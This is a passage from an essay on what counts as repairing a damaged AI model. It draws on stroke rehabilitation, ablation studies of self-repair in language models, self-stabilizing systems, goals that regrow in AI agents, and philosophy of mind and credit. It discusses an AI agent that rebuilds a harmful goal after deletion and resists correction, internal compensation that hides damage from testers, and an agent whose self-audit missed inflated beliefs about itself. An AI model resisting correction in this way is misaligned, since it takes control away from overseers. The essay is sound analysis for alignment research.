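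The defender could also require the edit to survive further ordinary training. Chhabra and colleagues did not test this, and there is reason to doubt that it would, since ordinary fine-tuning is what weakened refusal in these models. But even if the edit lasted as well as refusal does in an undamaged model, the later layer would still be compensating for what the earlier layers fail to send. Anyone who hesitates to call that repair must be objecting to how the model produces its refusals rather than how long they last.

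## The view that the original mechanism must work again

People who hold this view count restored behaviour as repair only if the process that produced it before the damage is producing it again. They would call the edit to the medical version of Llama 2 compensation rather than repair. They would call it repair if the developer of the bank's assistant reloaded the copy saved before the damage, since every part would then work as it used to.

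Researchers in stroke rehabilitation have developed this distinction furthest.

### Reaching for a glass

Healthy people reach for a glass mostly by moving the shoulder and straightening the elbow. After a stroke, many patients can't straighten the elbow far enough, so they lean forward to reach the glass. Saes, Mohamed Refai and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Quality of Reaching Movements Longitudinally Post-Stroke*, call it restitution when a patient's movements become more like those of healthy people. They call it compensation when the patient reaches the goal with a different movement from the one used before the stroke.

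One review covered 32 studies, with 1,259 patients in all, that measured reaching repeatedly, starting within the first six months after a stroke. The studies used 46 measures of movement, such as the hand's speed and smoothness. None had the explicit aim of separating restitution from compensation, though a few discussed what a particular measure might reflect. Half the studies held the patient's trunk still, which prevents leaning but doesn't show what patients do when they are free to lean. In the one study that also tested the underlying abilities separately, patients reached with normal accuracy although their grip and their control of single joints were still impaired.

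Nibras, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating Sensorimotor Recovery and Compensation During Exoskeleton Training Following Stroke*, tried to distinguish recovery from compensation. For four weeks, 53 patients trained in a frame that supported the arm and recorded its joint angles. Hand movement became smoother in all of them. The researchers also measured how two pairs of joints moved together, and compared this with the pattern in 11 healthy young adults. The coordination of both pairs became closer to the healthy pattern in 19 patients, while that of at least one pair moved further from it in the other 34. A standard clinical scale of arm impairment showed no significant difference between these two groups, before or after training.

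The labels for individual patients are rough. If each pair of joints had been equally likely to drift either way, about 13 of the 53 patients would have counted as "Recoverers" by chance. Only two patients finished within the healthy range on both pairs. The healthy group was also much younger, with an average age of 23.5 against the patients' 59.3, so the patients may not have moved like that even before their strokes.

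### How deep a recovery goes

In *How deep is your recovery?*, Caronni, Amadei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict. They divide the motor system into six levels.

| Level | Example of something to measure |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Whether the patient can move the glass |
| Hand movement | How accurate and smooth the hand's path is |
| Joint mechanics | How far the elbow straightens |
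| Muscle activity | Which muscles contract together |
| Neural circuits | How readily the pathway from brain to spinal cord responds to magnetic stimulation |
| Neurons | How many connections the surviving cells have, and how strong they are |

In their scheme, recovery is the return of one variable at one level to its normal range during a specified task. Compensation is a change within a level that makes up for a variable that has not recovered. The patient who leans has therefore recovered at the first two levels but not at the third, where the trunk compensates for the elbow. That compensation makes the recovery at the two levels above possible, so the same movement can be both recovery and compensation.

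Changes at deeper levels cause changes at the levels above, but often only once they pass a threshold. The pathway from the brain may become more responsive some time before the elbow straightens any further, so a clinician who measures only behaviour will miss this progress.

Caronni and colleagues ask how many levels down a patient's recovery extends, which they call recovery depth, rather than whether the patient has truly recovered. A steroid injection may let someone with a worn knee climb stairs again without restoring any cartilage, which makes the recovery shallow. They agree that a deep change is clinically irrelevant if it brings no benefit in daily life. But if two treatments improve behaviour equally, they consider the one that produces the deeper recovery better.

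Whether a change counts as recovery also depends on how we define the task. A patient who picks up the glass with the unaffected arm has recovered if the task is to move the glass, but is compensating if the task is to move it with the affected arm. Similarly, when the corrected Llama model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for fajitas, it had recovered if its task was to withhold the instructions, but not if its task was to refuse.

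The scheme's deepest level is a problem for the view that the original mechanism must work again. Neurons killed by a stroke have not grown back months later, but patients still improve because surviving neurons strengthen their connections or form new ones. Caronni and colleagues conclude that recovery at this level is "always a form of compensation", though they later soften this to "almost always". If repair required the original mechanism at every level, a patient who reached for objects exactly as they did before the stroke would still not count as repaired.

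An influential earlier definition, by Levin, Kleim and Wolf, is stricter than the one Caronni and colleagues propose, because it requires patients to perform the task "in the same manner as healthy controls". Caronni and colleagues object that nobody could verify that every feature of a movement has returned to normal. Ideally, they would compare each patient with how that patient would have been without the stroke, but no one can observe that, so clinicians use the normal range in healthy people. An AI developer is often better placed, because a copy of the model saved before the damage shows exactly how it worked then.

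### Disabling part of a network

To study compensation in language models, researchers disable a component while the model runs, a method called ablation. They replace the component's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on unrelated text. The component is often an attention head, a small unit that brings information from earlier words to the current position. It may also be an MLP layer, a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately.

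Each component adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next word. A component's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct word. If nothing else changed, ablating the component would lower that logit by the same amount. In practice the logit often falls by less, and researchers call the difference self-repair:

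self-repair = change in logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer could increase its contribution. Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the likeliest word also lowered it less. These changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest. The model compensated even though its training had not switched components off at random, which earlier researchers had suspected was how networks learn to cope.

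Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads and used the full range of text on which the models had trained. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one prompt to another. Sometimes the correct word scored higher after the ablation than before it. They identified two mechanisms:

- **Rescaling.** Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. On average this made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough guide.
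- **Anti-erasure.** Some neurons cancel part of what earlier components contribute. If a head adds *x* to the logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3*x*.

Neither mechanism makes the disabled head work again, so what these researchers call self-repair is compensation. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that the models were repairing themselves intentionally, but later suspected that some of the effect is a by-product of forcing a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce.

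### Backups or brakes

Researchers still disagree about whether models contain backup components that become active only when another component fails. Much of the evidence comes from testing GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of the model's preference for that name.

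In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three heads, and the correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight other heads had roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those eight at their earlier outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the eight heads had partly made up for the loss. Ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the same backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result in a vision model, where compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

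Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the signal from these core neurons in steps, from normal strength (*λ* = 1) through neutral (*λ* = 0) to its opposite (*λ* = −1), and measured how much each later component *r* contributed to the verdict:

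*E*ᵣ(*λ*) = ownᵣ + *γ*ᵣ*λ*

Here ownᵣ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core signal, and *γ*ᵣ is a fixed number describing how the component responds to that signal. The contributions of 68 of the 81 components changed roughly in a straight line as the signal weakened, whereas a backup that switched on after a failure would contribute a constant amount until the signal had weakened enough, and then more. For 52 of the 68, *γ*ᵣ was negative, so they already opposed the core signal in the undamaged model and opposed it less as ablation weakened it.

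The main experiment covers a single task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose components recognisably linked to words for truth or falsity. But they also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small on the task with the names. Seven followed the same rule, all acting as brakes. Gong and colleagues' figures don't rule this out, since their eight backups were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation.

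### Equal scores, different reserves

The best reason to care about the mechanism is that two systems can behave equally well now and fail differently later. A patient who leans forward to make up for a weak elbow may reach a glass as reliably as one whose elbow has recovered, but not when a seat belt holds the trunk back. Similarly, GPT-2 small loses little performance when the three main heads stop working. Yet ablating those heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of ablating each group separately, so the damaged model depends more on its backups than the intact one does.

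Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much damage compensation can hide. They write the loss that appears in the output as

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

where *D* is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, *R* is the gain when other heads suppress the answer less, *B* is the net change in what the remaining components contribute, and *N* is the effect of rescaling. They applied this to six models from the Pythia family, which share the same training data but range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The task was again to supply the right name.

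When damage to the heads removed 0.5 logits, the smallest model made up about 0.55, so its score was slightly higher than before, while the largest model's final score fell by about 0.38. A tester who saw only the scores would think the smallest model had escaped damage.

Its reserve is limited, however. The smallest model normally suppresses the correct answer by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest, and it can release that suppression only once. A second injury of the same size could therefore do much more harm. Compensation also hid damage when the researchers stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest model less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the final score fell by only 0.54. The researchers deliberately used a poor version of the method, so these figures don't show how much a well-made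 compressed model would lose.

Neuroscientists have a related measure, the "order" of degeneracy. *Functional compensation after lesions* (2020) describes degeneracy, the ability of other brain regions to produce the same output as the damaged ones. Its order is the smallest number of regions whose removal would abolish a function. An injury can lower that number without changing performance.

These cases show that testers should find out how much reserve a system has left, but not that the original mechanism is the best one. A new mechanism might be sturdier. The Llama models corrected with continuously updated probes withstood an attack that ruined the ordinary model's refusals, although harmless further training then undid their correction. The experiments also don't count against the view that restored behaviour is enough, because a system's reserve affects its later behaviour.

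### Finding the original mechanism

Redundancy makes it hard to say which mechanism was the original. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant if ablating it changes nothing, or whether it is important but compensated for. They also point out that the "backup" heads in GPT-2 small supply names on their own in other kinds of text, so a head may be a backup in one sentence and the main source of the name in another.

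A developer can't solve this just by recording which components matter in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component on every measurement in that model, including the effect of ablating it alone. The two differ only once the main components are missing.

Compensation may also be part of how the undamaged model works. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on ordinary text. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. Strengthening the earlier layer's contribution made the next layer correct it more strongly. This pattern was absent at the start of training and developed during it. If such a model is damaged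 and its later layers adjust, they may be doing what they always did with a different input, and it is unclear whether to call that a new route or the old one.

A defender of the view can reply by specifying the level at which the mechanism must be the same, as with stroke patients. If the original mechanism means the exact weights, almost no fine-tuning could restore it, and only going back to the old copy would count. If it means the pattern of answers, every full restoration of behaviour counts, and the view no longer differs from the view that restored behaviour is enough.

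At a middle level, the developer could study groups of components, finding those that produced sound advice in the original model and ablating them in both the original and corrected models. If the advice gets worse by a similar amount in both, the old route is probably back in use. If it worsens less in the corrected model, that model may have acquired a new route, or backups may be compensating for the loss, so the developer would have to ablate the known backups too. A correction need not always rebuild the old route, since there are internal signs that a model's refusal mechanism can survive damage that stops it from refusing.

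### When the original was at fault

Some systems never had a good original. The open models that Anthropic's automated researchers corrected had their faults from the start, so making an earlier mechanism work again would only have restored those faults. The original can also behave well for a poor reason. Suppose the bank's first assistant never gave dangerous medical advice because it refused every question that mentioned medicine, including where to find a pharmacy. A correction that taught it to recognise a dangerous dose would fail this view's test but leave customers better off.

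Redundancy can also protect bad behaviour. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) traces the Hydra effect to hierarchical structure in the training data, which leads models to spread the same predictive ability over several parts. It infers that a model will remain misaligned unless a correction replaces every way the model can produce the harmful behaviour. Disabling the main route to reckless advice could leave a backup that produces the same advice.

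Defenders can answer that "repair" applies only where something once worked properly, and that changing a system that was faulty from the start is improvement. This fits ordinary usage, since people don't call adding a lane to a bridge a repair. But it means that a repaired model can be less safe than one whose developer replaced the original mechanism with a better one.

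## The view that the system must do the repairing itself

On this view, the strictest of the five, a system has repaired itself only if its own processes brought it back and would do so again after similar damage. Reloading the old copy of the bank's assistant would make every part work as it used to but would not count as self-repair, because the developer would have done all the repairing. The other five corrections don't count for the same reason.

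The system can return to good behaviour through a different mechanism. When researchers disable an attention head and later components partly compensate, nobody outside the model helps, so this could count as internal repair even though the head still doesn't work.

The requirement that the system would recover again excludes recoveries that happen by luck. A model whose replies are partly random will sometimes follow an unsafe reply with a safe one, which is little evidence of what it would do next time. It also excludes recoveries that depend on a reserve that runs out, such as the suppression that the smallest Pythia model can release only once.

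A recovery can also look spontaneous when the system's surroundings caused it. For example, *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (January 2026) added a simple model of mood to language-model agents and put them through a scripted dialogue that included a reconciliation. Whenever the agents' mood recovered, the recovery began with the reconciliation. Giving the mood more inertia changed the shape of its fall and rise but not when the recovery started. To find out whether the agents could recover by themselves, a tester would have to leave out the reconciliation.

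### Rules that lead back from any state

Computer scientists have a precise version of this criterion. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, considered networks of machines in which each machine can read only its neighbours' states. Some states of the whole network are "legitimate", meaning correct. A self-stabilizing system meets two conditions:

- Convergence: from any state at all, the system reaches a correct state after a finite number of moves.
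- Closure: from a correct state, every possible move leads to another correct state.

Dijkstra's first example is a ring of machines that have to take turns, as they might when sharing a printer. Suppose there are four machines, and each holds a number from 0 to 3. The first machine may move when its number equals the fourth machine's, and it moves by adding one to its number, going from 3 back to 0. Each of the others may move when its number differs from that of the machine before it, and it moves by copying that machine's number. The ring is in a correct state when exactly one machine may move.

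Suppose a fault leaves the ring holding 0, 2, 1, 3, so that three machines may move at once. The table shows one way it could recover.

| Move | Numbers afterwards | Machines that may move next |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 0, 2, 1, 3 | Second, third, fourth |
| Fourth copies third | 0, 2, 1, 1 | Second, third |
| Third copies second | 0, 2, 2, 1 | Second, fourth |
| Second copies first | 0, 0, 2, 1 | Third, fourth |
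| Fourth copies third | 0, 0, 2, 2 | Third |

The ring is now in a correct state. The third machine moves next, then the fourth, which makes all the numbers 0. The first machine then moves to 1, and the turn goes round the ring again.

Any other order of moves would also have led to a correct state. Dijkstra left the short proof to the reader. Some machine can always move, because if the second, third and fourth cannot, all the numbers are equal and the first can move. The first machine must eventually move again, because the others only copy and will run out of new numbers to copy.

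The other three machines hold at most three of the four numbers, so they lack at least one. New numbers enter the ring only through the first machine, which counts through all four and so eventually reaches a number the others lack. It then can't move until the second, third and fourth machines have copied that number in turn. At that point all four machines hold the same number, and only the first may move.

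The ring recovers through its normal operation, and no part of it diagnoses the fault. A machine that reads only one neighbour cannot detect whether one machine or three may move, and it follows the same rule in either case.

Self-stabilization repairs a system's state but not the rules that do the repairing. According to lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, the guarantee covers faults that change anything in the machines' working memory, but not faults that change their program code. If a fault altered the third machine's rule so that it never copied, the ring in the example would stop for ever at 0, 0, 2, 2.

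In a language model, the weights correspond roughly to the code, while the conversation so far and any notes the model keeps correspond to the state. The bank's assistant has a fault in its weights, and it cannot repair them because they stay fixed while customers use it. At most, such a model could recover by itself from a fault in its state, such as a misleading message earlier in the conversation.

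### Returning to an attractor

Many systems have no list of correct states, so researchers describe their recovery using attractors. An attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards from nearby states and then stays in. Its basin of attraction is all the states that lead to it. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a small push, but a push over the rim takes it out of the basin.

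A system can return to its attractor without returning to its exact earlier state. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies creatures in Lenia, a computer simulation in which patterns keep their shape as they move across a grid. A creature can change its position or heading and still be in the same attractor. When the researchers blocked small areas of the grid, creatures that turned further took longer to recover and became more distorted while recovering. A tester who cares about a creature's shape would call this a full recovery, but one who cares about its heading might not.

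*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (Masumori, Sato and Ikegami, July 2026) examines a system that repairs itself after much heavier damage. The system is a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same small neural network. Each cell holds 16 numbers and updates them based on their current values and those of its eight neighbours. Starting from a single cell, the grid grows a picture of a lizard in about 50 steps and then maintains it with roughly 500 living cells.

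The researchers damaged the lizard by setting every number inside a circle with a five-pixel radius to zero, and the lizard grew back. The state of the whole grid jumped far from where it had been, then returned gradually over hundreds of steps. The researchers interpret this as a return to an attractor, though they call the evidence suggestive rather than a formal classification.

Cells far from the wound helped to repair it. Even an undamaged lizard's cells keep making very small changes. The researchers blocked these changes, but not larger ones, in all cells beyond a chosen distance from the wound. Regrowth was significantly worse until the unblocked zone had a radius of 14 pixels, which included about 74% of the living cells. The exact distance is uncertain because the researchers tested only eight trained models and could have missed a small effect further out. But the result suggests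 that the activity that maintains the system also repairs it, as in Dijkstra's ring.

Masumori and colleagues damaged some of the pictures during training so that the automata would learn to recover. Earlier researchers had found that automata can withstand some damage even without such training. Masumori and colleagues therefore suggest that learning to maintain a picture already creates a basin of attraction, and that training with damage only widens it.

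Their experiment has the same limit as the ring. The damage changed the cells' numbers but left the neural network that updates them intact.

### Goals that grow back

Also in July 2026, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, applied the idea of an attractor to goals. He asks what would happen if someone deleted the explicit statement of a goal from an AI system, such as a line in its prompt. He distinguishes three ways to have a goal:

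- A goal is stored if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system.
- It is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself are constrained so that they do not drift away from it.
- It is possessed if the system's ordinary processes would regenerate a roughly equivalent goal after someone deleted the statement, and the new goal would again control behaviour.

The last condition matters because a system might restore the sentence without acting on it.

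If the bank's developer writes "give cautious advice" in the standing instruction, that goal is only stored, and nothing brings it back once someone deletes it. Goertzel thinks most current AI systems are like this, with the exception of OmegaClaw, his team's design for agents that combine a language model with a long-term memory. As one of these agents pursues a goal, the goal affects many of its memories, which then guide what it does next.

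A goal may survive deletion only because the system had another copy. A tester can check whether the goal was rebuilt by watching behaviour immediately after the deletion. If the behaviour never falters, there was probably another copy, but if it falters and then returns, something has rebuilt the goal. Goertzel proposes deleting the statement of the goal, erasing the memories that support it, and cutting its links to action.

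To make possession measurable, he defines a distance from the goal. It is zero when the goal is secure and fully controls behaviour, and it rises as memories disappear or connections break. The natural unit is the expected time to recover. Goertzel's account leaves out the equations, but a simple version of his two conditions for possession, with *V* as the distance, is:

average *V* after one ordinary step = *V* − 1, whenever *V* is above zero

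*V* after damage of size *d* ≤ *V* + *Ld*

The first condition means that the system's normal operation brings it back towards the goal. The second means that a small amount of damage moves it only a small distance from the goal. *L* is the largest number of extra recovery steps that one unit of damage can cause. If *L* is 3 and a tester erases five memories from a system whose goal is secure, the goal should return within 15 steps on average. If erasing a sixth memory raised the average to 200 steps, the second condition would have failed.

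Enough damage would destroy everything the goal could regrow from, so the first condition can hold only within some basin. Goertzel defines a goal's regenerative depth as the amount of damage it can suffer and still return, and he expects this depth to differ between kinds of damage. To check the measurement, he proposes leaving out some kinds of damage at first, then testing whether the measured depth predicts how the system recovers from them.

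### Many small changes

Goertzel's earlier paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), examined how an AI system could rewrite parts of itself without losing its main goals. It dealt with changes the system chooses. The newer account adds changes that happen to the system, such as forgetting, and Goertzel argues that both kinds need the same mathematics.

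The main question is whether the system can repair itself as fast as changes and damage accumulate. Suppose each round of changes and damage adds 6 to *V*. If the system can repair 10 before the next round, *V* never rises above 6. If it can repair only 4, *V* grows by 2 each round and passes 100 after about 50 rounds, although no single round looks serious.

Goertzel therefore wants a checkpoint that allows a change when the system is healthy but blocks the same change when the system has not yet recovered from earlier damage. The checkpoint and repair can't replace each other, because the checkpoint does nothing about gradual forgetting, and a single change it allows might be too large to recover from.

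Repair also uses computing resources. In Goertzel's design, an attacker could weaken a goal without touching it, by leaving the repair processes with too few resources. Goertzel would therefore guarantee those processes a minimum amount.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have measured a goal's regenerative depth yet. Goertzel wrote a technical paper with the theorems and a plan for building the system, but in July 2026 he said only that experiments "will be done soon". No results seem to have followed by early December.

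*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026) measured recovery times for drift in reasoning, a simpler problem than the loss of a goal. It tested an agent with a built-in controller that detects when the agent's reasoning is becoming unstable and restrains further changes. When the agent recovered, it took 4.00 reasoning steps on average. This average excludes the runs in which the agent did not recover, so it does not show how often recovery works.

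In the same experiment, an agent without the controller also became more stable after the researchers corrupted the evidence, but it settled on a wrong interpretation. A tester who measured only stability would have wrongly counted this as a recovery.

Unlike Dijkstra's ring, the controller has to detect a problem before it can respond, and a system may be unable to detect its own faults. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes an OmegaClaw agent that audited seven of its beliefs about itself. According to the agent, five were inflated and the audit caught none of them. The problem was discovered only when one of Goertzel's colleagues challenged the beliefs. This is an anecdote, and the agent's messages are inconsistent about how many inflated beliefs the colleague caught.

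The agent suggested scheduled audits that compare beliefs from different parts of its memory, whether or not it has noticed anything wrong. Goertzel agreed and revised his mathematics. In the new version, no penalty for dishonesty can make an agent avoid faults that its checks cannot detect.

### Who wrote the repair rules?

Dijkstra wrote the ring's rules, Masumori and colleagues trained the automata to recover, and a developer would write the repair rules for Goertzel's goals. Someone could object that these systems only carry out repairs that people designed.

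One reply is that a capacity to repair can come from outside and still be the system's own, like the abilities a language model gains in training. Evolution gave people the ability to heal a cut, but the body still does the healing. On this view, whether a repair is internal depends on whether anyone has to step in when the damage occurs.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the standard for good behaviour rather than the rules the machines follow. Dijkstra writes that he chose which states of the ring would count as legitimate. For someone who wanted two machines to be able to move at once, the ring's "repair" would be a fault.

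López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make a similar point about living things in *A Matter of Time*. They argue that returning to an attractor is "too permissive" as a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They count a system as autonomous only if it regenerates the constraints that make it work. A cell does this by producing the enzymes and membranes that keep it alive. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees, but it doesn't rebuild its sensor or set its own target temperature.

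The ring and the lizard fail this test because neither can rebuild its rules. Goertzel's system comes closer to passing when it regrows a goal, but it still depends on repair rules that a developer supplied.

A defender of self-recovery can reply that López-Díaz and Gershenson are asking what makes something autonomous or an agent, but a system might repair itself without being either. For example, a thermostat can bring a room back to a temperature that someone else chose.

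This reply works, but it requires a claim of self-repair to specify what the system can repair. The ring can restore its numbers but not its rules, and the automata can restore their cells but not the network that updates them. A reader told only that either system is "self-repairing" might expect it to recover from damage that would stop it permanently.

### Restoring the wrong goal

The other main objection is that a system which restores its goals will restore bad ones too, so better self-repair makes it harder to correct. Suppose the bank's developer replaces the assistant with an agent whose goal is to sell as many shares as possible. When the developer deletes that goal, the agent rebuilds it from its memories of past sales.

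A reader's comment on Goertzel's account objects that the distance *V* measures how far a system has moved from its current attractor, but not whether the move was damage or a justified change. Some language models already partly resist steering, and this resistance, which protects them from an attack, could also block a correction.

A defender of this view can answer that the view defines repair without recommending it in every case. A return counts as recovery only if the restored behaviour is acceptable, so an agent that regains a harmful goal has not recovered. But the developer still has an agent that resists correction, and people still have to judge which of its goals are acceptable.

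Goertzel thinks goals should be able to change, but only deliberately and under supervision. His 2024 paper includes a version in which goals evolve at a moderate pace, and his newer account sends deliberate changes through the checkpoint. But the reader points out that the checkpoint compares the size of a change with the system's capacity for repair, without testing whether the new goal is better. It could therefore let through a small change for the worse or block a large, urgent correction.

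*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes separating keeping a goal from revising it. An inner loop keeps the agent on its task by repeatedly putting the original instructions back into its context and watching for drift. If the agent still keeps departing from the goal, an outer loop may reformulate the goal, break it into smaller ones or ask a human overseer to clarify it.

This gives people a way to change the goal, but the outer loop starts only when the agent persistently fails to follow its current goal. An agent that successfully pursued a harmful goal would not trigger it. The overseer would also need a way to start a revision, and the inner loop would have to keep the new goal rather than restore the old one. One possible solution is to make accepting correction part of what the system restores.

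Another reader of Goertzel's account raises a further difficulty for systems with several values. With limited computing resources, restoring one value may weaken another, so the system might never return to its original balance. This reader adds that there is then no obvious point in the system's history to restore, unless someone outside the system chooses one.

An agent that asks an overseer for help has not recovered entirely by itself unless the overseer is part of the system, in which case it may have.

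## The view that the corrector is part of the system

On this view, there is no single right boundary between a system and the people and tools that correct it. The unit that recovers may be the model, the model with its filter, or the whole bank, including the developer who noticed the reckless advice. If the larger unit finds and corrects its own faults, it has repaired itself, even if the model inside it could not have done so.

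People already speak this way about organisations. When an editor catches a reporter's mistake, the newspaper has corrected itself, although the reporter has not.

### Where a mind stops

The general argument comes from the philosophy of mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) compares three people who must judge whether a shape on a screen will fit into a slot. The first rotates the shape mentally. The second can press a button that rotates it on the screen. The third has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the implant's work counts as thinking, so does the button's. The main difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and whether that matters is the point in dispute.

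Players of the video game Tetris can rotate a shape with a button or in their heads. A 90-degree turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to choose which button to press, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes down what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. The philosopher Gertler considers this claim about beliefs more contentious than the one about mental processes.

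Not everything a person uses becomes part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily access its contents, and trusts what he reads there. It may also matter that he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it. Another person could qualify for similar reasons, such as one partner in an unusually interdependent couple.

The main objection is that such parts are too easy to detach. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but his brain goes everywhere with him, so the notebook looks like an accessory. Clark and Chalmers answer that a part only needs to be reliably available when it matters. Brains also fail at times, for example when people are asleep or drunk.

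The bank's filter meets this standard if it runs on every answer, but a developer who checks the assistant once a year does not. The standing instruction is more like Otto's notebook than the filter is, because the model reads the instruction and acts on it, whereas the filter overrides the model's output.

This argument also limits what a withdrawal test can show. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing an external part lowers a system's competence, just as removing part of its brain would. If the assistant's advice becomes reckless without the filter, its good advice depended on the filter. But a system also depends on its own parts, so the test doesn't show whether the filter was one of them.

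The objection still matters in practice, because the recovery of the larger system is no use to people who download only the model's weights.

### Whose success is it?

Counting the corrector as part of the system doesn't settle how much each part contributed to the recovery. Philosophers who study knowledge face a similar problem, because many think that people know something only if they deserve credit for getting it right.

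Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes a man called Temp who checks the temperature of a room on a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading varies at random. But a hidden helper controls the heating, and whenever Temp looks, the helper makes the room match the reading. Temp's beliefs are therefore always true, and not by luck. Pritchard still denies that Temp knows the temperature, because the reading should depend on the room's temperature, not determine it.

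John Greco's account of credit explains this verdict. According to a review of his book *Achieving Knowledge*, he treats an ability as a fairly stable disposition to succeed in a given environment. His example is the baseball player Derek Jeter, whose hits are to his credit because they come from his skill. Similarly, people know something when their own reliable abilities are the most salient part of the explanation for their true belief. The helper's work explains Temp's success, so Temp doesn't know.

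Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, defends a case that is harder for this account. Morris arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees the way to the Sears Tower. The stranger, who knows the city very well, correctly tells him it is two blocks east. Morris now seems to know where the tower is, but the stranger's knowledge explains this success far better than anything Morris did.

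Greco replies that Morris has a relevant ability, telling good testimony from bad, and that people who succeed together can share the credit. Lackey agrees that Morris needs some such ability. Morris would not have gained knowledge if he would also have believed a drunk, or someone who said the tower was in France. But this ability doesn't explain how he came to be right about the exact location, and he couldn't have told the stranger from a competent-looking liar.

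Lackey also argues that sharing credit would make too many beliefs count as knowledge. Fiona looks out of her car window and correctly believes that she sees a barn, unaware that it is the only real one in an area full of fake barn fronts. Philosophers who hold the credit view deny that she has knowledge, because she was lucky to look at the real one. Yet her eyesight contributed more to her success than Morris's judgement did to his, so no standard of credit can include Morris and exclude Fiona.

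Riggs (2008), in *Two problems of easy credit*, responds by distinguishing credit as praise from credit as attributing a success to someone. Morris may deserve no praise for asking the way, but his success could still be attributable to him. Only attribution matters for repair, since nobody needs to decide whether to praise a model.

Pritchard solves this by setting two separate requirements. The belief must be safe, meaning it could not easily have been false, and it must be creditable to the believer "to a significant degree", though the credit need not be primarily theirs. Fiona fails the first requirement and Temp fails the second. Morris meets both, provided few people near the station would have misled him.

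It is unclear how to measure such a degree. In *The Cake Theory of Credit*, Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio observe that many philosophers treat credit as a cake of fixed size, so that a bigger slice for one contributor leaves less for the rest. They point out that different causes may have no common unit of comparison. Salience doesn't solve this, because it depends on who is asking. The police may blame a car crash on speed while city planners blame the traffic layout, and Greco accepts that both can be right.

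### Sharing the credit for a recovery

Suppose the bank's assistant starts quoting interest rates at random, and a clerk changes the bank's actual rates to match each quote. Together, the assistant and the clerk form a system that never misquotes a rate, but the assistant contributes only random numbers. Someone who treats the two as one system can fairly say that the system has recovered, but not that the assistant has improved.

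Suppose an AI agent processing a loan application finds that two documents conflict. It asks a specialist which one is correct and follows the answer. Like Morris, the agent relies on someone else's knowledge, but it deserves a significant share of the credit because it noticed the conflict, chose whom to ask and would have rejected an absurd reply. Its share would be much smaller if it had carried on until a supervisor stopped it, even if the customer received the same loan.

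Asking who noticed the fault, who diagnosed it and who fixed it is more informative than giving a single percentage for the agent's share, which would hide these differences. Pritchard's safety requirement adds the question of whether the whole system's recovery could easily have failed. If the supervisor only happened to be looking at the screen that afternoon, the bank was lucky and can't rely on recovering next time.

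### A basin around corrigibility

Some researchers hope that an AI system and its overseers can form a joint system that keeps improving. This depends on corrigibility, the AI's disposition to accept and help with correction.

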